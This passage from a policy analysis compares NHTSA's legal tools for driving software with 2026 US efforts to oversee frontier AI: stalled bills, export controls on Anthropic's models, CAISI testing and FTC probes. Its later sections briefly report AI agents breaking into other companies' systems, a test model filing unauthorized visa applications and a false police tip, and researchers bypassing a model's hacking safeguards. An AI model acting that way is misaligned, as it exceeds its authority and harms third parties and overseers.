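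The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court's reasoning could eventually affect civil service protections too. That would matter at NHTSA, where an engineer may have to recommend a recall against a company whose owner is close to the president.

### Whether the reporting order needed public comment

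The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to them before the rule can bind anyone. NHTSA did not do this for the reporting order. It took comments on the order's paperwork burden, but under a different law and after the order was in force. No court appears to have decided whether that was enough.

NHTSA's best argument is that the 1966 Act lets it demand reports "by general or special order". Congress apparently expected that the agency might send the same demand to many companies at once. The reporting order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served, and it supports the agency's defect investigations. It requires these companies to provide information but does not regulate how they design or operate vehicles.

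The order does, however, look much like a rule. It covers more than 100 companies, defines terms such as "crash" and "notice", and imposes duties that last for years and are backed by fines. The order names the companies it covers, but it could still be a rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act's definition can include requirements that apply only to particular companies. NHTSA also cannot defend the order as guidance, since companies have to obey it. And NHTSA created the older early warning reports through a regulation, which suggests that it could have done the same here.

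I think the statutory wording gives NHTSA a slightly better case. But the longer the agency keeps renewing a supposedly investigative order, the more the order resembles permanent regulation. If NHTSA lost, it could reissue the same requirements after taking comments, but it might have to go without the reports for a year or more. The regulation it is now planning would remove this risk.

### What a driving standard would face in court

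A new safety standard faces more obstacles than any of NHTSA's other tools. Judges consider whether it is arbitrary, as the Sixth Circuit did with a tire rule in *Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation* (1976), and whether it is stated in objective terms, as the 1966 Act requires. NHTSA has interpreted the 1972 restraints ruling to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated exactly.

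Objective tests are difficult to design for driving. If NHTSA published a fixed course with a pedestrian stepping out at the same point each time, a company could program its car to pass, and the result would reveal little about how the car drives on other streets. If the agency varied the course, a company that failed could complain that the test was not objective. In 2016 NHTSA suggested that it might ask Congress to clarify the objectivity requirement.

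Some later writers are more optimistic about rules. In *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Owens (2025) argues that regulators can use their existing powers to develop a set of representative traffic scenarios and base performance requirements on them. Owens, a former acting administrator of NHTSA, now works for Nuro, an automated vehicle developer that would benefit from predictable federal rules.

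In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) criticizes the reporting order for collecting crash data without setting any safety requirements. He wants NHTSA to reconstruct crashes in simulation and update its standards after each one. Simulation could help with objectivity, because a computer can repeat a scenario exactly. But each update to a binding standard would normally need public comment and could bring another lawsuit, so NHTSA could not revise its rules nearly as often as companies revise their software.

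A finished standard has some legal protection because an agency must justify canceling it. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not given adequate reasons for canceling the passive restraint rule under the Reagan administration. A later administration that wanted to drop a driving standard would also have to explain why.

### Which powers are safest

| | Reporting order | Investigation | Recall | New driving standard |
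|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major questions | Low risk, since the Act authorizes reports | Low risk | Low risk for a specific fault | Some risk, and much more if it amounts to licensing |
| No deference on statutes | Some risk over which companies and products it covers | Low risk | Low risk, since judges already define defects | Some risk over what "objective" means |
| Jury trials | Affects contested fines for missing reports | Affects contested fines for refusing to answer | Affects fines but not the repair itself | Affects contested fines for violations |
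| Removal of officials | Little direct change | Little direct change | Little direct change | Little direct change |
| Main weakness | NHTSA skipped public comment | Cannot make a company change anything | NHTSA must prove a defect | Slow, and companies can sue before it takes effect |

NHTSA's safest option in court is to open an investigation. Doing so does not require a company to change its vehicles, so a judge has little to overturn, and the Act clearly lets the agency ask questions. But an investigation protects people only if it leads to further action.

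The recall is the legally safest of NHTSA's powers to change how a car drives. Congress expressly authorized it and has strengthened it several times, and the main precedents are about fifty years old. NHTSA also uses it against one company at a time, with evidence of actual failures, whereas to uphold a new standard, judges must accept a prediction about an entire industry. But a recall usually comes after the failures have begun, and it determines only what one company must repair.

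### What the lack of lawsuits proves

NHTSA now rarely has to defend its rules in court. Between 1966 and 1986, courts decided 17 challenges to its rules on the merits. In the next thirty years they decided seven, none brought by a major manufacturer or its trade association, according to Mashaw and Harfst. Companies almost never fight recalls in court either.

This doesn't show that judges would approve everything the agency does, because companies have good commercial reasons to give in. A former NHTSA enforcement lawyer quoted by Mashaw and Harfst said that GM won the X-car case but lost sales because of the publicity. Complying with the reporting order also costs far less than a lawsuit, and a robotaxi company may not want customers to know that it is suing to keep its crashes secret.

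People who want stricter oversight often cannot sue, because they have to show that the agency's decision has injured them or is about to. Public Citizen, a consumer group, tried to challenge a tire pressure rule that it considered too weak, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because a small increase in the risk of a crash was too speculative. A group that objected to the 2025 cuts in crash reporting could face the same problem. Judges are therefore more likely to hear claims that NHTSA has done too much than claims that it has done too little.

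The silence is still some evidence in NHTSA's favor. Tesla and GM can afford good lawyers, and if the agency's authority over driving software were obviously weak, one of them would have had reason to say so when a recall covered two million cars. But a fine of tens of millions of dollars for late crash reports would give a company a reason to challenge the order itself. New companies may also have time to sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the usual six-year limit for challenging an agency's action starts only when that action injures the company bringing the case. A start-up that NHTSA adds to its list in 2027 could be the first to challenge the legality of the 2021 order in court.

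## Stalled bills and executive action on frontier AI models

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. No federal agency has a statute on them comparable to the vehicle statute NHTSA already had when driving software arrived. In 2026 members of Congress tried to write one, while the executive branch relied on older laws about defense production and exports, and on agreements that companies could, at least formally, decline.

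### Bills that stalled in 2026

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House did pass a bill on a related subject that week, on charging data centers for the full cost of the new power they need, according to Saxena's outlet, Broadband Breakfast.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most comprehensive proposal. Their June 4 discussion draft would have put existing federal AI programs into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

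In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from a broader measure called the Great American AI Act. The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
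|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year; register with the Commerce Department |
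| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

This is stricter than the safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which manufacturers would have written and judged themselves. But the verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is even harder to make objective than the driving competencies that worried Sidley.

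The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. NHTSA has no such power over a robotaxi fleet. California's power to suspend a permit is more similar, but it has no time limit.

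### Disputes over committees, departments and state laws

On July 23, the House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no vote or other action since then. A committee may still have approved some version of the bill, because Saxena mentions a measure with very similar duties.

Rival bills would give the work to other departments. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the most powerful models to pass through Energy Department testing before developers could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan wanted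 the Commerce Department in charge so that the public could see its work, rather than have it "buried inside the national security apparatus," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Each department has its own congressional committees, so choosing a regulator also means choosing which members of Congress oversee it. Automated trucks made faster progress than cars partly because one committee could put them in a highway bill that Congress had to renew anyway. The frontier AI proposals were not attached to a bill of that kind.

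Preemption also divided members. In its announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office defended the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though the sponsors' summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

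The 2018 complaint about the automated-vehicle bills applies less to this bill. It would free companies from state rules on only a few subjects, and the statute itself would contain much of what replaced those rules. But the minimum content of a safety framework and the licensing of verifiers would depend on rules that the Commerce Department had 180 days to write. NHTSA's record with rules that Congress ordered gives little reason to expect Commerce to meet that deadline.

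Party leaders disagreed about whether to legislate. In September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, thought AI companies could regulate themselves. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on an unreleased bill, but he was unsure it would advance. President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

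Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, and these bills, like those on automated vehicles, will lapse in January unless they pass. The FRONTIER Act may have better prospects in the next Congress than most of its rivals. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the incoming Democratic majority in the House, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI.

### State laws on frontier models

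California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile written binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

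These laws matter outside the three states because a developer usually offers the same model nationwide, and anyone can read the framework it publishes for California. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can follow California's rules in San Francisco and ignore them in Austin. But the state AI laws mostly require companies to publish and report, and do not appear to let an official take a dangerous model out of service, as California's DMV did with Cruise's cars.

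### The Defense Production Act reporting duty

The first federal duty aimed at frontier models rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president influence domestic industry for the sake of national defense. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." In 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the Act to collect reports from companies developing powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they protected those weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave.

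Commerce had begun requiring these reports by January 29, 2024, but for months it published neither the detailed requirements nor a proposed rule, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo by the Institute for Law & AI. The department had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of industries important to defense, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. It had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. NHTSA similarly stretched its power to demand information with its 2021 reporting order, but it published the order and, later, most of what companies filed.

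Scholars disagreed about whether the Act could support this. LawAI considered the public arguments against Biden's order legally dubious, including the claim that the Act is about production rather than restriction. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) called the Act an unlikely basis for government vetting of models, because its information powers exist mainly to help administer its other provisions. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A company that reports its test results is providing information, which section 705 plainly covers. Ball and Frazier were instead concerned with companies having to hand over unreleased models for officials to test. No court settled the question.

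In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the FRONTIER Act later adopted. It does not appear to have finished the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, about a year after the reporting began. He could do so without the repeal of a statute or a public comment period. A final rule would have required the new administration to explain its reasons for undoing it, as NHTSA must do to delay the emergency braking standard.

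The Act is also less permanent than the vehicle safety law. Congress has to renew it periodically, and the term in force during Biden's order ran only to September 2025.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing work lasted longer. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

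On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if someone got past its protections.

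CAISI can examine a dangerous capability before the public has access to it, whereas NHTSA usually learns about faults in driving software after a crash. But the agreements give CAISI no power to delay a release or require a change, and NIST describes them as "driving voluntary product improvements." NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any led a company to fix something.

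The expansion came after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given it only to selected organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. On the day of the new agreements, Ball and Frazier argued that the president could not force companies to submit models for review but did not need to. They proposed a voluntary test of two or three weeks, after which the government's cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, towns and businesses prepare.

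### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The administration adopted a version of that idea a month later. President Trump had been ready to sign an order in late May but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

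Under section 3, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public could wait considerably longer.

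In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. But the president's June order has the NSA decide which models are covered and gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role. Secrecy has an obvious justification when a test shows how to break into a power company, but it also means that developers may be unable to see why the NSA did or did not designate their models.

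Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The government may still be able to block a model under other laws, because another part of the order preserves whatever authority agencies already have under them. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

### The letter to Anthropic on June 12

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two models it had just released, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever they were, including foreign employees at its American offices. U.S. permanent residents did not count as foreign. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter came after another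 American company warned officials. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter became public on June 16, when Bloomberg obtained and published it.

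On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30 after a review of the security concerns. The models had been offline for most users for 18 days.

This was much faster than the car cases. California's DMV took weeks to suspend Cruise, and NHTSA took more than two years to obtain the Autopilot recall. Speed matters when software can help a stranger break into a hospital's computers the day it comes out. But the DMV published its reasons and told Cruise what it had to prove, whereas Anthropic said the letter it received gave no specific national security rationale, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The company therefore had to guess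 what would satisfy the department.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell an individual company that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. The bureau had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about products bound for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

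Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare before the text was public, found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. Export law covers technology that has no physical form. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in California counts as an export to the employee's home country, so copying a model's weights onto a foreign engineer's laptop is probably an export too.

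Most of the people the letter cut off had only typed questions and received answers from Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to call a "release" of technology, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau itself said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

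The department's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. With enough questions, a foreign laboratory can extract some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has complained of this. Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule on exports inside the United States does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the original source. The analogy is good, though distillation may be easier than that kind of reverse engineering.

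Another weakness is that the letter covered every foreign person, including a Canadian paralegal, while the military-intelligence rule names particular states. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would have interpreted the statute for themselves. The major questions doctrine could have weakened the department's case further if it tried to apply the same reasoning to the whole industry.

The department had its strongest case against foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, yet they were among the first people Lutnick exempted. The exemption makes sense if the aim was to keep hacking tools from the public while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, but it fits poorly with a law meant to keep technology from leaving the country.

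A court may never rule on any of this. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Anthropic had a commercial reason to negotiate with the department that controlled its access to customers, much as Tesla has had reasons to file recalls it disagreed with.

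### De facto licensing and the administration's answer

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, two weeks after the letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone but, at the government's request, started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

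The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now determines what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, as a licensing agency would. No law requires a developer to ask permission, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The center calls the program voluntary "in name only."

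The center also worries about abuse. Officials could in principle name one political party a trusted partner and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale, without telling anyone. It points to the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute that began in February. But it accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. Above all, it calls on Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

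Administration officials have defended the government's actions. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter in advance but said they did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The executive order disclaims licensing, and the president maintains that existing law gives him enough power.

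These answers address legality better than they address the effect on companies. Section 3(c) limits only the framework in that section, so in strict legal terms the June 12 letter did not contradict the order, though the center calls it a stark contradiction. If Anthropic did respond badly to a serious warning, the government had a reason to act that would not apply to a more careful company. But a developer deciding whether to refuse the next request can't rely on that distinction, because the government has never published what counts as a careful response.

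"Licensing" is still a slightly misleading word for two episodes in one summer. A company that applies for a license usually knows the criteria and the deadline and can appeal a refusal. OpenAI had none of these protections, although it was legally free to refuse the request. It may also have had its own reasons to agree, since Anthropic had chosen to restrict the first Mythos in April without any order. The evidence supports the center's claim that officials influenced when two companies could release their models, but it is weaker support for the existence of a standing system for every model.

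The FRONTIER Act would only partly address the problem. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the technology. A later Secretary could cite the same risk and avoid the procedure's hearing, time limit and duty to inform Congress.

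### How LawAI's ranking held up

In a memo written while Biden's order was in force, LawAI tried to predict which older laws the government would use. It examined how far existing authority could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. LawAI concluded that existing authority could not support all of it, and ranked the available laws by their likely usefulness.

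LawAI put the Defense Production Act first and thought the government reasonably likely to use it again. It put export regulations second and called new uses of them "likely in the near future." The other promising candidates were the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many sanctions; conditions on federal funding; and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). LawAI was more doubtful about a wartime section of the Communications Act of 1934, reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and several laws on biological and chemical weapons.

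The ranking correctly put first the two tools that presidents have used to impose duties on frontier developers, and the memo also discusses "is informed" letters. Presidents do not seem to have relied on any of the more doubtful laws. They also have not used the emergency economic powers law for this purpose, probably with good reason. It bars controls on "informational materials," which could include a model's answers, and according to the Harvard Law Review, it is a weaker legal basis than the export regulations.

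The order of the list held up less well. The Defense Production Act had the stronger legal basis but led only to reporting, which the next president ended. Export control had a weaker basis but took two models away from the public within hours. LawAI deliberately, and sensibly, did not estimate how each use would fare in court. That omission matters less than one might expect, because the June letter had taken effect before any judge could rule on it.

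A list of statutes also could not cover everything that happened. CAISI's tests depend more on a company's consent than on legal authority, and they have outlasted both compulsory measures. The Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Lawfare considered legally dubious, used the government's power as a customer in a way the memo's list does not include.

### Binding force, publication and duration

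| Measure | Binding on companies | Published | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act reports | Yes | The executive order, but not the detailed requirements at first | About a year, to January 2025 |
| Proposed quarterly reporting rule | No | Yes, as a proposal | Apparently never took effect |
| CAISI testing agreements | No power to block a release | Announced, with few details | Since August 2024, in renegotiated form |
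| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | No, it binds only agencies | Yes | Still in force |
| Export-control letter of June 12, 2026 | Yes, for Anthropic | Only through the press | 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No, a request | OpenAI disclosed it | 12 days |
| Testing framework of August 2026 | No | Not by September | No end date announced |
| Joint commitment of October 2026 | No | Yes | No end date announced |

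On August 3, almost exactly at the president's deadline, a White House official announced that the administration had finished the testing framework. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no details of how the government would measure a model's hacking ability or report the results. The White House still had not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. NHTSA's guidance of 2016 to 2021 was also voluntary, but it was public, so anyone could judge whether a company had followed it.

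In October the White House and several leading developers published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that left important questions unanswered. The commitment improves on the August framework simply by being public. Like the voluntary safety assessments for automated vehicles, it depends on companies continuing to comply, and they could stop when a competitor gets ahead.

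Neither of the binding federal measures lasted much more than a year. Each depended on one administration's decision, and an executive order or letter is as easy to withdraw as to issue. NHTSA's recall power, by contrast, comes from a statute that does not expire.

The testing center's position may be less secure than its record suggests. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It formally remained part of the Commerce Department. No statute specific to the center protects its testers' findings if they discover a dangerous flaw in a model that the White House wants released, or find nothing wrong with one from a company the president dislikes.

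## Consumer protection, medical and other regulators applying older laws to AI

Staff at CAISI test what malicious users could do with a frontier model. Other federal agencies handle cases where ordinary use of an AI product harms someone, such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot or a patient whose scan a program misreads. These agencies also rely on older laws and have some of the same powers as NHTSA, which can demand information, investigate defects and obtain recalls. The FTC covers the widest range of AI products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers far fewer but has much stronger powers over them.

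### What the FTC can do

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children although its own tests show that the chatbot discusses methods of self-harm, the FTC could probably call the advertising deceptive. If the company promises nothing about safety, the FTC has to prove unfairness, and the company can argue that the benefit to children who use the chatbot for homework outweighs the harm. NHTSA doesn't need a broken promise, because a car can be defective whatever its maker said about it.

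The FTC's closest match to NHTSA's reporting order is Section 6(b) of the same Act, which lets the agency order companies to answer written questions even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. The FTC normally uses it for one-time studies, but the statute allows "annual or special, or both annual and special, reports," and lets the agency demand them "by general or special orders." NHTSA relies on almost the same phrase in its own statute. In theory, the FTC could order chatbot companies to report serious injuries on a continuing basis, but it has not tried to. An order to ten or more companies would also need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which helps explain why most of the agency's studies cover fewer than ten.

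The FTC has less power to punish. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although it can seek penalties from one that breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. A first case therefore tends to end in a settlement that sets conditions on the company's future conduct.

### Orders to delete models

Some of those settlements have required companies to destroy software. In 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, agreed to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep benefiting from data it had no right to use.

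This remedy would suit a dangerous chatbot poorly, because the complaint would concern what the model tells people rather than where its training data came from. The models in these cases were also small parts of a business, and the companies agreed to give them up. No court appears to have decided whether the FTC could force an unwilling developer to delete a general-purpose model that cost billions of dollars to train.

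The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a better precedent. The chain's face recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted some of them. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the related images and models. The FTC objected to how the system performed and the harm it caused, much as NHTSA does in a defect case. But the order bound only Rite Aid, a user of the technology, whereas a recall would have covered the product everywhere it was used.

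### The companion chatbot inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The agency wanted to know how the companies test these chatbots and limit their use by young people (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Holyoak, then a Republican commissioner, had pushed for the study, citing reports that one company's employees might have warned it about weak protections for young users.

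The FTC does not appear to have published any findings in the nearly 15 months since. That is not unusually slow for this kind of study. The FTC took about a year to publish a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025), and a study of social media companies took nearly four years. But a study that takes this long is of little use as a warning, whereas NHTSA's reporting order brought in crash reports within days.

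Two of the companies changed their products soon after the inquiry began. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that September, and in November Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations on its app, Character.AI. The inquiry may have contributed, but grieving families had already sued both companies, and legislators were preparing new rules. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026.

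### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

The FTC opened a more adversarial investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed it on September 30, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. On October 14, the FTC sent each of these two companies a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

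The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might make a case. When an unreleased model breaks into a stranger's website, the victim has not bought anything from the developer or relied on its promises. But if the developer told customers that its models were under control, the FTC could call that claim deceptive. The FTC would then be penalizing the company for what it said about safety, which could make the models safer only indirectly.

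The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic had already warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency is treating Anthropic differently. The agency is close to the White House. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the president can now dismiss commissioners at will.

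That task force has announced its own reporting requirement for AI companies. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. The department had not processed any of them. Police in Philadelphia also received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The task force responded on October 9 that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

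The statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with leading developers, but it cited no statute, did not define an incident, and set no penalty for failing to report one. NHTSA's order includes all three, as well as a deadline in days. An AI company trying to comply with the October demand would have to guess whether it covered, for example, a model that sent one unwanted email, and a company that ignored the demand could object that it cited no law.

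### The Rytr order and its reversal

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, a small company that sold AI writing tools. One tool produced detailed customer reviews from very little input, and some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of them. The FTC argued that the tool's only likely use was to deceive shoppers. That December, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Ferguson, who objected to treating a tool as illegal because customers might misuse it.

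On December 22, 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers, according to Inside Privacy. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* traces the decision to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to review its past orders. Rytr consented, and agency rules let commissioners reopen a final order whenever they think the public interest requires it, as Alston Privacy explains.

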